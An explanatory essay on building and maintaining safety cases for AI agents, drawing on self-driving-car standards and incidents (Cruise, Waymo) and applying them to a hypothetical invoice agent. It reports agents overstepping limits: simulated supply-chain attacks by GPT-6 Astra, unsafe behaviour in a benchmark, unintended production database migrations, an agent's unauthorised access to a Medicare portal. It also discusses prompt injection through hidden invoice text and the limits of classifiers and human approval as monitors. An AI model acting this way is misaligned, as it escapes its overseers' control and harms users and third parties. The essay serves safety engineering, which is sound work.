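Comparisons between models under the same conditions are easier to interpret than a single rate. Mint reports that the institute found GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation, tampering with software that other people will install. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. These rates don't predict how often customers will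 see such behaviour, but a developer replacing Sol with Astra in an existing agent would have good reason to test again whether the agent stays within its boundaries.

### Scenarios written by a language model

Because experts take a long time to write test scenarios, researchers increasingly have language models write them. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a suite of 1,072 scenarios for software agents this way in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. They divided unsafe behaviour into 16 types, such as drifting away from the original goal or exceeding one's authority. For each type, human experts wrote seven complete scenarios, and GPT-5.4 used these as examples to produce 100 more. Filtering left 60 of the 100, which together with the seven written by experts makes 67 per type.

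In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. According to a summary, a building has passed all its inspections, but the underlying records show that the fire inspection is still open. GPT-5.4, playing an impatient user, presses the agent to use the summary and move on. The agent looks at the records, prepares a note that there is no problem, and closes the permit. GPT-5.4 also simulated the agent's tools and judged whether it had acted safely. Other models and human reviewers checked some of these judgments.

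Jia and colleagues tested each of 12 models twice on every scenario, once with instructions describing it as trusted to work independently and once with instructions warning it against exceeding its limits. On average, the judge rated 47.1% of runs unsafe, and the rate exceeded 70% for several models. The warning reduced the rate for most types of risk. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o-mini, were old, so the average is weak evidence about the best current agents.

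The 47.1% is also not a rate for ordinary work. Jia and colleagues put a trap in every scenario and had a second model push the agent towards it, but most invoices contain no trap. For the same reason, a perfect score would not show that an agent fails in fewer than 0.28% of its real tasks. That bound applies only to scenarios drawn from the same source as the suite's, and no company's real tasks come from that source.

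Even for that source, 0.28% may be too optimistic. GPT-5.4 modelled 960 of the scenarios on 112 written by people. If an agent that handles one scenario safely also handles its variants safely, the suite contains closer to 112 independent tests than 1,072, and a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 2.7%. GPT-5.4 also applies the pressure and judges the outcomes, so the suite may miss failures that the model neither writes a trap for nor detects as a judge.

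Hodge and colleagues, who test autonomous robots, also use results to guide the search. A language model on a laptop receives the robot's requirements and descriptions of the robot and its surroundings, then proposes a layout of obstacles. A second model criticises the proposal, and a simulator runs the improved version. If the robot nearly fails, the first model varies that layout to find the point of failure. Otherwise, it tries something different. Hodge and colleagues report that this finds more hazards in simulation than the simpler methods they compared it with.

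A search like this would suit the invoice agent. The model could start with a normal invoice, add a second currency, move the total to page two, and then make more of whichever changes began to cause mistakes. The process moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2, where the developer can deal with them, and leaves a record for the safety case.

The search cannot establish how much remains in area 3. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that a description of an ODD may not capture every possible scenario, and a model that works from the description will tend to omit the same scenarios. Failures may also remain after the search stops finding them, because the model may have stopped generating new scenarios or may be generating many variations of the same one.

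Random samples are better for this purpose. If a trial of 10,000 randomly chosen invoices reveals 12 kinds of problem that each occurred once, the chance that the next invoice has a new kind of problem is roughly 12 in 10,000. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which biologists also use to judge how many species a survey has missed. It works because a random sample keeps the invoices in their natural proportions. A generator deliberately distorts those proportions, so 40 failures in 500 generated invoices could correspond to 1,000 failures a year or to none. A developer therefore needs the generator to find weaknesses and the random sample to estimate how much is still unknown, though neither can estimate what an inventive attacker will send next month.

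### Adding evidence from the design

At a conference in June 2026, Koopman called it "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety", as James (2026) reports in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*. He meant that safety also requires engineering. Engineering can also make testing more informative, because knowing a system's design reduces the number of trials needed.

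One way to use such knowledge is conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing* (2020) applies to autonomous systems. Engineers state how confident they already are in the system, then combine this with the test results under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with their prior confidence. Suppose the design gives them 90% confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in 100,000, and they want 95% confidence that it is no higher than one in 10,000. For the remaining 10%, they assume an error rate just above one in 10,000. They then need about 8,300 error-free invoices, compared with 30,000 by the simple formula.

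The saving depends entirely on the 90%. An engineer can justify such a figure for a short program that compares two numbers, but would struggle to justify one for a language model's reading of an unfamiliar invoice. *Assessing safety critical systems from operational testing* also concedes that some targets will stay too high to verify in practice.

The company can get by with even fewer trials if it tests the model and the checking program separately. Suppose a trial of 3,000 invoices shows that the model proposes a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 invoices. The testers then plant 300 wrong proposals, and the program stops them all, so it misses fewer than one in 100. If the program catches the model's real errors at least as well as the planted ones, fewer than one invoice in 100,000 leads to a wrong payment. This takes 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, although the combined claim deserves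 somewhat less confidence than either of its parts.

The condition is hard to meet because the planted errors have to resemble the ones the model makes, including those that a fraudster induces, and the program must not share the model's weaknesses. A program that takes the order number from the model's own summary would accept any number the model had misread. A fraudster whose bank account is already on the approved list would get past both the model and the program, and this calculation doesn't cover that loss.

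For the invoice agent, premise 5 therefore holds for moderate claims about ordinary mail. The company can show an error rate below one in 1,000 within a few weeks, and a lower rate if it has independent checks. It can't quantify what attackers will do, but it can lower the agent's payment limits until it could afford the losses from the worst day.

The developer of the general office agent has no population of tasks to sample. It could divide users' requests into kinds and test each separately, but 500 kinds with 3,000 trials each would produce 1.5 million results. Many of these would be drafts and decisions on which two competent judges would disagree. The tests would cover only those 500 kinds and could show failure rates only down to one in 1,000, which offers little assurance against failures as serious as deleting an archive.

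## The safe stop: what an agent can fall back to

Even a thoroughly tested vehicle will sometimes meet a situation it can't handle, and it then needs a safe way to stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary for automated vehicles, defines the term as a stable, stopped condition. A human driver or an automated driving system brings the vehicle to this condition to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when the trip cannot continue. The trip might be cut short by a breakdown, a fault in the driving system, a departure from the operational design domain (ODD) or a driver who ignores a request to take over. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged front laser scanner might stop where it is.

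In an ordinary car the driver decides where to stop, but under UL 4600 the vehicle has to decide for itself because, as UL notes, it has no human operator to deal with faults. Premise 6 similarly requires a software agent to have a state in which it can wait without causing further harm.

An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) criticises SAE J3016 for making the minimal risk condition depend on what the driving system can manage. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys the sensors a car needs to find a clear path to the shoulder. The "attainable" condition is then a stop in the lane. The "expected" condition is a stop on the shoulder, because the shoulder is free and the car can still steer, so the driving system has failed to reach it. Without this distinction, a system that can only stop in its lane would reach its minimal risk condition by definition.

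A standard for agents would have the same loophole, because any program can stop. The task has to determine the expected state. For the invoice agent, the expected state might be that every invoice is scheduled for payment, handed to a clerk, or untouched, and that the clerk has a list showing the status of each.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the rest of the crash from reports that Cruise commissioned. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

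The car pulled over to reduce risk, but its collision software had wrongly classed the impact as a side collision. The car also had its own position wrong. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. Remote assistance staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if a slipping wheel had not triggered a gradual stop.

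The investigators found no hardware or software failure, so the fallback itself had what SOTIF calls functional insufficiencies. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems and estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a test fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one. Cruise reported that with the updated software, the car would have stayed where it was.

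Staying put can also cause trouble. Cruise's cars had already blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved off so quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even under pressure to clear the road.

A fallback therefore needs its own safety argument, including evidence that the system still has an accurate picture of its surroundings just after something has gone wrong. Existing rules only partly require this. The standard for such manoeuvres, ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024), does not cover how a system detects its own failure and decides to start one, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the United Nations rules, notes that their text did not require manufacturers to report stops in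 unsafe places or conflicts on the way to a stop. An agent's developer should count both kinds of event as failures, because a fallback can reach a stop and still fail, as the Cruise car's did.

### A payment batch and a database migration

Suppose the invoice agent stops partway through a day's 400 invoices because its language model provider has an outage. It has dealt with 180 of them, scheduling payment for 176 and passing four to a clerk. For the next invoice, it has sent the payment request but received no confirmation. It hasn't opened the other 219.

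Most of this is easy to undo, because no money has left and the clerk has two working days to cancel any of the 176 payments. The unconfirmed payment is harder to handle, because the restarted agent may pay the bill twice if it repeats the request, and the supplier may never get paid if the agent moves on. The company can solve this by giving each payment a reference made from the supplier and invoice numbers, and having the payment system reject any reference it already holds. The agent can then safely repeat the request. A separate program has to report to the clerk how far the batch got, since the agent can't write a message without its model.

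The payment system is still running and will send the 176 payments once the clerk signs off the schedule. The company wants this in an outage, but if the agent was stopped because someone noticed it approving forgeries, the company also needs to freeze the payments. With a two-day delay, up to 800 payments worth at most $4 million could be waiting. Neither kind of stop can recover money already sent, but a freeze would give the bookkeepers time to find the forged payments among those waiting. It would also make some genuine payments late.

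The general office agent can end up in a much worse position. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of incidents in which the company's agents took more initiative than users intended. In one incident, an agent tried to run migrations on a production database (one in live use). A migration changes how a database organises its records or moves them to another database.

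Suppose the owner of a web shop asks the office agent to move 80,000 customer records to a new database while the shop stays open. At ten o'clock, the agent switches the website to the new database and starts copying the records. After copying 50,000, it reaches its limit of 50 steps and pauses, as its developer intended. The remaining 30,000 customers can't log in, and orders placed since ten o'clock exist only in the new database.

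The old database still has all 80,000 customers, but if the owner switches the website back to it, the shop loses track of 140 new orders that customers have already paid for. The agent notifies the owner, who may be at lunch and may not know how a database works, and the website keeps taking orders in the meantime. If the agent has also scheduled a job to delete the old database at midnight, that job will destroy the 30,000 uncopied records unless somebody cancels it.

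The agent could try to clean up before it pauses, but it might make the same kind of mistake as the Cruise car. If it wrongly concluded that the website was still using the old database, it might delete the new one as an abandoned copy, along with the 140 orders. Finishing the migration might be safer than stopping or going back, but a fixed limit of 50 steps would apply regardless.

### Designing for interruption

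Much of this danger comes from the order of the steps. The agent could instead build and check a complete copy while the website still uses the old database, then transfer any recent changes and switch the website to the copy. If the copying were interrupted, the shop would keep working and the server would hold an unused copy. The invoice agent's two-day delay also holds actions before they take effect. Staging actions in this way has drawbacks, since an airline may sell the last seat while a booking waits for approval, and someone still has to check the staged action before it goes through.

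Reversal works best when an action has an exact opposite and nobody has relied on the result yet. A database can group changes into a transaction and automatically cancel them if something interrupts the work, but this doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a severity scale based partly on reversibility. The scale runs from 0, for a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. A recent backup may restore the rows, but nobody can retrieve leaked code from everyone who has copied it.

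Bensalem and colleagues propose checkpoints alongside fallbacks such as human takeover, but checkpoints help only if they come at points where the task can safely stop. For the migration, that is before the switch to the new database. Spending limits can also stop a task at the wrong point. With a limit of $500 a day, the office agent might buy a flight to Oslo for $320 and then find that the return flight costs $290. The limit would block the second purchase, leaving the user with only an outbound ticket. A program could check the total before the first purchase, provided the agent has identified the two flights as parts of one trip.

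The agent could also refuse to begin an irreversible step. In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, a language-model classifier reviews actions in place of the user. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user what to do. If there is no user to ask, the software ends the process. That resembles a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it leaves any half-finished work as it is.

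In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 8% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Even a correct refusal can come too late. If the agent refuses to continue only after copying 50,000 records, the shop is no better off than after the 50-step pause.

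None of these measures should depend entirely on the model. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) distinguishes a stop performed by the driving system from one needed because that system has lost power or computing capability. An agent's developer has to plan for the second case too, with ordinary software that records what the agent has done, cuts off its access and cancels any jobs it left running.

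### Handing over to a person

A Level 3 car asks its user to take over when it can't continue, because it can't guarantee a minimal risk condition by itself. If the user doesn't respond, the UN rules require the car to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle-security company. Drivers who respond may still be slow, as in the simulator studies that Brewer and colleagues cite.

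In an experiment reported in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people supervise agents. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

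The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a shop owner would. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was making auto mode the default for many customers. Its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment but less conclusive. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but a careful reviewer would do the same if only 3% were dangerous. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users may choose different modes for different work, which could explain part of the gap.

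The invoice company should therefore be cautious about relying on the clerk who caught 34 of 40 planted payments. The clerk may well do better than the testers, because comparing a payment with a delivery record is a more definite task than judging a computer command. But the auditors planted those payments over a single month, so the company should repeat the test to find out whether the clerk stays attentive.

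People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of the individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, but the difference suggests that a developer should ask for approval once, before the migration begins, and mark the irreversible steps in the plan. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is compatible with its experiment if they review a few important changes instead of hundreds of routine ones.

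Some users supervise an agent by watching it work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, based on millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often. Interrupting can stop a mistake early, but it may also happen at a point where the task can't safely be left unfinished.

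These users differ from drivers mainly in how much time they have. A driver may have two seconds to react, while the clerk can take an hour over a stopped payment batch because nothing gets worse in the meantime. The shop owner can't take that long, because every new order makes the two databases harder to reconcile. Handover works well once an agent has reached a stable state, but it isn't a substitute for reaching one.

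Premise 6 holds for the invoice agent if its payments wait before going out, carry unique references and can be frozen. It also holds for an agent that only reads files and writes drafts, because that agent can stop at any moment. An agent that changes live systems has a usable safe state only in procedures for which someone has worked out and tested safe stopping points in advance. The general office agent has no safe state it can rely on, because the user can start a task for which nobody has done that work. For any agent that publishes a document or sends a message, the last safe point to stop is before it does so.

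## Keeping the safety case valid after release

Stopping safely deals with a single failure. The developer still has to find out whether the failure contradicts the safety case, and correct the agent or the case before the failure happens again. A safety case can also become false without any visible failure, for instance because the provider has changed the model. Premise 7 holds if the developer can detect such changes and keep the safety case true.

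### Measurements that can refute a claim

UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the standard's definition, in which a claim in the safety case depends on how a metric, supported by evidence, compares with a threshold. The manufacturer measures the metric while the product is in service. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, if a safety case claims that a truck always leaves cyclists at least 1.5 metres of room, a single pass at 1.2 metres refutes the claim.

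SPIs can also test assumptions about the surroundings. A manufacturer that excludes snow from a truck's ODD might assume that the city has no more than two snowy days a year and set that limit as an SPI. A third snowy day would breach the SPI even if no trucks were driving.

Ordinary performance metrics aren't tied to a claim in this way. Passengers care how smoothly a car takes corners, but a rough ride doesn't make any claim in the safety case false. For the invoice agent, the share of invoices closed within a day is an ordinary metric, and it can improve even while the claim about wrong approvals becomes false.

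ISO 21448's clause on the operation phase covers what to observe after release and how to evaluate and resolve the problems found. ISO gives field monitoring of SOTIF incidents as an example, and notes that an insufficiency may be unknown at any point in a system's life. UL 4600 ties each safety performance indicator (SPI) to a particular claim, which helps engineers find the part of the argument that needs repair.

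The company with the invoice agent could start with two SPIs.

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Action after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay only bank accounts on the approved supplier list | A separate program compares every scheduled payment with the list each night | One payment to an unlisted account | Freeze all scheduled payments, withdraw the agent's login and find out how the payment got through |
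| The agent wrongly approves fewer than one invoice in 1,000 | A bookkeeper checks 40 randomly chosen invoices a day before the money leaves | Four wrong approvals in 1,000 checked invoices | Have a clerk approve every payment until the company has found the cause, changed the agent and repeated the trial |

The first claim is absolute, so even a single one-cent payment to an unlisted account would refute it. The second is about a rate, and one wrong approval in 1,000 checks could be chance. Four would be strong evidence against the claim, because an agent exactly at the limit would make four or more in only about 2% of such samples. In both cases the company counts the error even if the clerk stops the payment in time.

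The second SPI is rather slow. If the agent's error rate jumped to one in 100, the bookkeeper would need about ten working days on average to find four wrong approvals, and the agent would have made about 40 by then. The company could get an earlier warning by counting how often the program that checks order numbers blocks a payment, since it examines all 400 invoices a day. The company should also decide in advance how it will respond to a breach and who may change a threshold, because otherwise the easiest response will be to raise the threshold.

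### Waymo and the school buses

Passing a school bus with its stop arm out is illegal throughout the United States, but it seldom injures anyone. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* cites figures from the road-safety agency NHTSA showing that vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses nationwide from 2014 to 2023, fewer than four a year. A driverless-taxi company that counted only collisions would therefore take a long time to discover that its cars were passing buses illegally. A safety performance indicator (SPI) that counted the illegal passes would reveal the problem much sooner.

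Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's explanation. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20, and in wide use from mid-September, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the car drove on.

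Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus whose stop arm was still out. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On October 30, an internal safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. All 3,067 affected cars had it by November 17, eight weeks after the first case. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. It issued a formal recall in December.

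NHTSA opened an evaluation on October 17 because of media reports, according to its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Every school bus in Austin carries cameras that record vehicles passing it illegally. In November, Austin ISD, the city's school district, wrote to Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations by its cars since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo assured the district in a letter of November 5 that software updates were in place. Waymo didn't finish installing the fix until November 17, so some of those five cars may not have had it yet. That can't explain the further violations that FOX 7 Austin reports for December 11 to January 12.

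The last of these had a different, or at least an additional, cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

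Because the car did stop, a metric that tracked only recurrences of the September prediction error would have recorded this incident as a success for the fix. An SPI for the broader claim, that the cars remain stopped for school buses, would have recorded a breach. ISO 21448 supports the broader choice, since its scope includes remote assistance that can lead to hazards. The invoice company should likewise count all wrong payments, not only those caused by the last error it corrected.

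The first fix was apparently not enough. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo reported the fix complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Later changes may therefore have succeeded, although schools were closed for part of that time and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. Waymo's original explanation may also have been incomplete. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025 (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026), and if any of them happened before the August release,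 that release was not the only cause.

Waymo could also have narrowed its ODD while it looked for a lasting remedy. Austin ISD asked it to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school, and was still asking in late January. In two other recalls, Waymo did restrict its operations first. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits after finding that its cars might drive into flooded roads, and limited freeway driving because they might enter closed construction zones.

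Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Austin's school police have issued more than 7,000 violations to passing vehicles, compared with 24 for Waymo. But an assistant chief of the school police told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is unfair in one respect, because its fleet encounters far more buses than any one driver. Still, a fine may be enough to change a person's driving, whereas an error in a fleet's shared software is repeated in every car until engineers correct it.

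### What changes around an agent

Waymo could trace the problem more easily because it owned all the affected cars, knew which software each one ran, and could link the behaviour to a particular release. A company that rents its language model may not even know that the provider has updated it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, point out that such updates break the assumption that the certified configuration stays fixed, as it does for certified aircraft software.

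A model update can affect thousands of companies at once. A company that uses an agent to process invoices may see only a product name, which stays the same when the provider replaces the underlying model. It also can't inspect the training data to check, for example, whether the new version was trained on fewer handwritten invoices. The company can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes, but providers eventually withdraw old versions.

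The company can also run the same 200 test invoices every night, including the bracketed credit note and the invoice with hidden white text. If the agent starts to handle them differently, something has probably changed. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, the company should run each invoice several times and compare the rates. The tests would detect large changes but could miss an update that affected only unusual invoices.

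The agent's tools can change while the model stays the same. If an update makes the payment system read dates in the American order, a payment that the agent schedules for 04/05, meaning May 4, will leave on April 5. A website's owner can also move a button or rewrite the terms of sale.

Permissions can change too. An administrator might let the invoice agent edit the supplier list so it can correct misspelt names. This would invalidate the evidence that the agent's login cannot edit the list. The SPI for unlisted accounts would not reveal the problem, because any account the agent added would be on the list. The company needs a separate nightly check that the agent's permissions still match those in the safety case. The general office agent's permissions change in normal use, because users connect new accounts whenever a task requires one.

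### Working out what a change affects

Before changing a system, engineers can do a change impact analysis. They identify the claims that depend on the altered part, decide which evidence is still valid, and repeat the tests for the rest. This saves work only if engineers can change parts of the system separately.

Suppose the invoice company replaces its language model. The payment system's settings and its refusal of 50 payments to unlisted accounts do not depend on the model, so that evidence remains valid. The trial on 10,000 archived invoices has to be repeated with the new model, which the company can do overnight because bookkeepers have already established the right answers. Repeating the attack tests takes more work. The old attacks may fail on the new model while others succeed, so a tester has to look for new ones.

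The clerk caught 34 of 40 planted payments, but that rate may depend on the model. If the old model typically got the amount wrong and the new one typically chooses a plausible but wrong supplier, the clerk may miss more of the errors. When the auditors repeat the trial, they should therefore plant errors like those the new model makes.

Engineers can't divide the model itself in this way, because nobody can identify the part that reads amounts and show that new training left it unchanged. An update can also improve a model in one respect and worsen it in another. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, became more persistent but less reliable at staying within its authorised limits. All the evidence about the model's behaviour therefore needs to be renewed after an update, even one the provider describes as minor.

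The parts of an ordinary system can also be less separate than they look. When Waymo changed how its software predicted other road users' behaviour, an older feature began to send cars past school buses. An analysis limited to the changed code could have missed this, so engineers also have to trace which other parts use that code's results. For the invoice agent, they have to check everything that uses the model's output, such as the program that compares order numbers.

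### Continuously updated safety cases

If the model, tools and permissions keep changing, an annual review of the safety case will usually come too late. Researchers have therefore proposed connecting the case directly to measurements from the running system.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes linking the measurements to the risk model behind a system's safeguards. For the invoice agent, such a model could start with 100 wrong approvals a year and a clerk who stops 85% of them, leaving 15 wrong payments a year. If a new audit shows that the clerk now stops only 60%, the number of wrong payments rises to 40. At $5,000 each, the expected annual loss grows from $75,000 to $200,000, which is still below the finance director's limit of $500,000. The company should find out why the clerk is missing more errors, but it doesn't need to shut the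 agent down that day.

Lee and colleagues describe tools for maintaining AI safety cases. One would help the developer build the case and update it automatically after each round of design or testing. Another would let a government body or accredited assessor check its completeness and consistency. A registry would keep the approved versions so that overseers could trace changes. If the invoice agent failed a nightly test, such tools could mark the claim about wrong approvals as unsupported and alert the person responsible for it.

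The evidence for these proposals is still limited. Lee and colleagues apply their method to the government tender-evaluation system, which shows that the method can describe a real AI system but not that continuous updating detects problems sooner or prevents more harm than periodic reviews. A company could test this by introducing changes, such as a different model or an extra permission, and measuring how many the updated case revealed and how quickly.

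Automatic updates are also limited to claims that somebody has already written, and better tools won't change that. A program can replace an old error rate with a new one, but if Waymo's case had contained no claim about remote assistants' answers, new data on the driving software would not have added one. Somebody has to investigate each serious breach and check whether the argument is missing a claim. Nightly updates could make such a review less likely, because the case will look current even if nobody has read it.

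### Reporting and handling incidents

A company's measurements help other people only if it shares them. In the United States, an NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to NHTSA, Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required report on January 28. Blad reports that NHTSA had opened an investigation by January 29.

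The school-bus violations caused no collisions, so a crash-reporting order was of little use for detecting them, and NHTSA acted on media reports instead. A rule for agents that required a report only after a financial loss or an injury would likewise do little to detect violations that caused neither.

Detecting and reporting an incident can take much longer when an agent is involved, as a case in Australia shows. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the government on September 10. A rule requiring a report within five days of discovery would have informed the government by September 5 at the latest, but it would not have shortened the month or more before OpenAI knew. A crash leaves a damaged car or an injured person, and Austin's buses carry cameras, but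 an agent may leave only log entries that nobody reads. Standards for agents therefore need to require monitoring for unauthorised access as well as set a deadline for reporting it.

Requiring companies to report every SPI breach would penalise those that measure the most. A company with 50 strict thresholds would have more to report than one with two lenient ones. Regulators could avoid this by defining the reportable events themselves, such as any unauthorised access or any payment above the agent's limit, and leaving the other thresholds to the safety case.

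The people who respond to an incident also need protection from the system. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023), the third edition of UL 4600 added material on ways to put a crashed vehicle into a safe mode when it has ended up in an unsafe position, hazards from parts that activate or carry power after a crash, and instructions for handling the incident safely. The edition also accounts for the possibility that people other than the emergency services may be at the scene.

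The first person to respond to an incident with the invoice agent could be a bank's fraud officer or a night-shift technician who has never used it. That person needs instructions for freezing the payments and revoking the agent's login, along with a list of jobs that could still run. Like a live cable in a wrecked car, a scheduled job can do further harm during the response, such as deleting a database while someone is trying to restore it.

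Premise 7 holds for the invoice agent if the company can detect changes to the model, keeps its payment checks outside the model, and gives someone the authority to stop the agent after a breach. For the general office agent, a developer can keep the claims about forbidden actions up to date by monitoring permissions. But the developer has no archive of tasks with known correct answers to rerun after a model update, and has few claims about the agent's work that measurements could refute. Users can also change the system after it has been assessed, for example by connecting a new bank account.

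## Who makes the case, who assesses it and what a certificate attests

A user who connects a new bank account to the general office agent changes a system that other companies made. A model developer trained the language model, and an agent builder added the instructions, tools and checks. The deployer connects the agent to real accounts and runs it. One company can have several of these roles. The invoice company has so far been both builder and deployer, but many companies would buy an invoice agent from a software firm.

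In that case, no single party could write the whole safety case. The model developer knows how the model did in its tests but has never seen the company's mail. The builder knows how the order check works but not whether the clerk will read the payment schedule. The company knows its clerk and its suppliers but can't inspect the model. Premise 8 holds if an assessor can judge a safety case that draws on what all three know, and a buyer can tell from the certificate what the assessor judged.

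### Components made for an unknown product

Car makers have the same problem with the parts they buy. If a supplier develops a camera for one car, the two companies can agree on who analyses what. But a supplier that sells the same camera to ten car makers doesn't know which windscreen it will sit behind. Such a camera is an element out of context, a component assured on the basis of assumptions about a product its maker doesn't know. ISO 21448 provides for both arrangements.

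The supplier writes down its assumptions and shows that the component performs well enough if they hold. The car maker has to show that they hold in its vehicle. ISO notes, for example, that the optical properties of the windscreen can matter for a camera. Suppose the supplier assumed glass that lets through 85% of the light and showed that the camera then detects pedestrians at 90 metres. If a van maker fits tinted glass that lets through 75%, the supplier's tests don't show that the camera will detect pedestrians at that distance in the van. The van maker can change the glass, ask the supplier for new tests or run its own.

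ISO's term "insufficiency of specification" also covers requirements that engineers derive from another element's assumptions. So if the van maker's requirements omitted the supplier's assumption about glass, the shortcoming would be in the van's specification, even if the camera worked perfectly.

### Four assumptions for the model in the invoice agent

A language model is an extreme case of an element out of context, because its developer may sell it to thousands of companies for thousands of purposes. The developer could still state assumptions for the model's use in an invoice agent.

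| Assumption | The developer's reason for stating it | Can the deployer verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads only English documents of up to ten pages | Its accuracy tests covered nothing else | Yes. The mail server checks the length, and a language detector catches most foreign text |
| An ordinary program checks the supplier, amount and order number before any payment | The model sometimes proposes wrong payments | Yes. The deployer can plant wrong proposals and see whether the program stops them |
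| A person catches at least 95% of the wrong payments in the schedule | The developer's claim about losses depends on human review | Yes, but in this company the assumption is probably false |
| No document contains text written to steer the model | The model might follow such text | No. Anyone who can email the company can make the assumption false |

The company has already tested the assumption about human review, and its clerk caught 34 of 40 planted payments, or 85%. A clerk who caught 95% on average would miss six or more out of 40 only about 1.4% of the time, so the company can't rely on the developer's claim about losses. It could add a second clerk. Two clerks who each caught 85% independently would together catch almost 98%, but the real figure would probably be lower because they would tend to overlook the same plausible payments.

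The assumption about steering text is different because no deployer could ever verify it. It works as a disclaimer, making the developer's part of the safety case look complete while the deployer takes on a risk it can't measure. A standard for agents should therefore require the developer to state what the model does when an assumption is false, much as UL 4600 requires a manufacturer that excludes snow to explain what happens when it snows. If the developer reported that its model followed planted instructions in 4% of attempts, the deployer could at least use that figure when setting payment limits.

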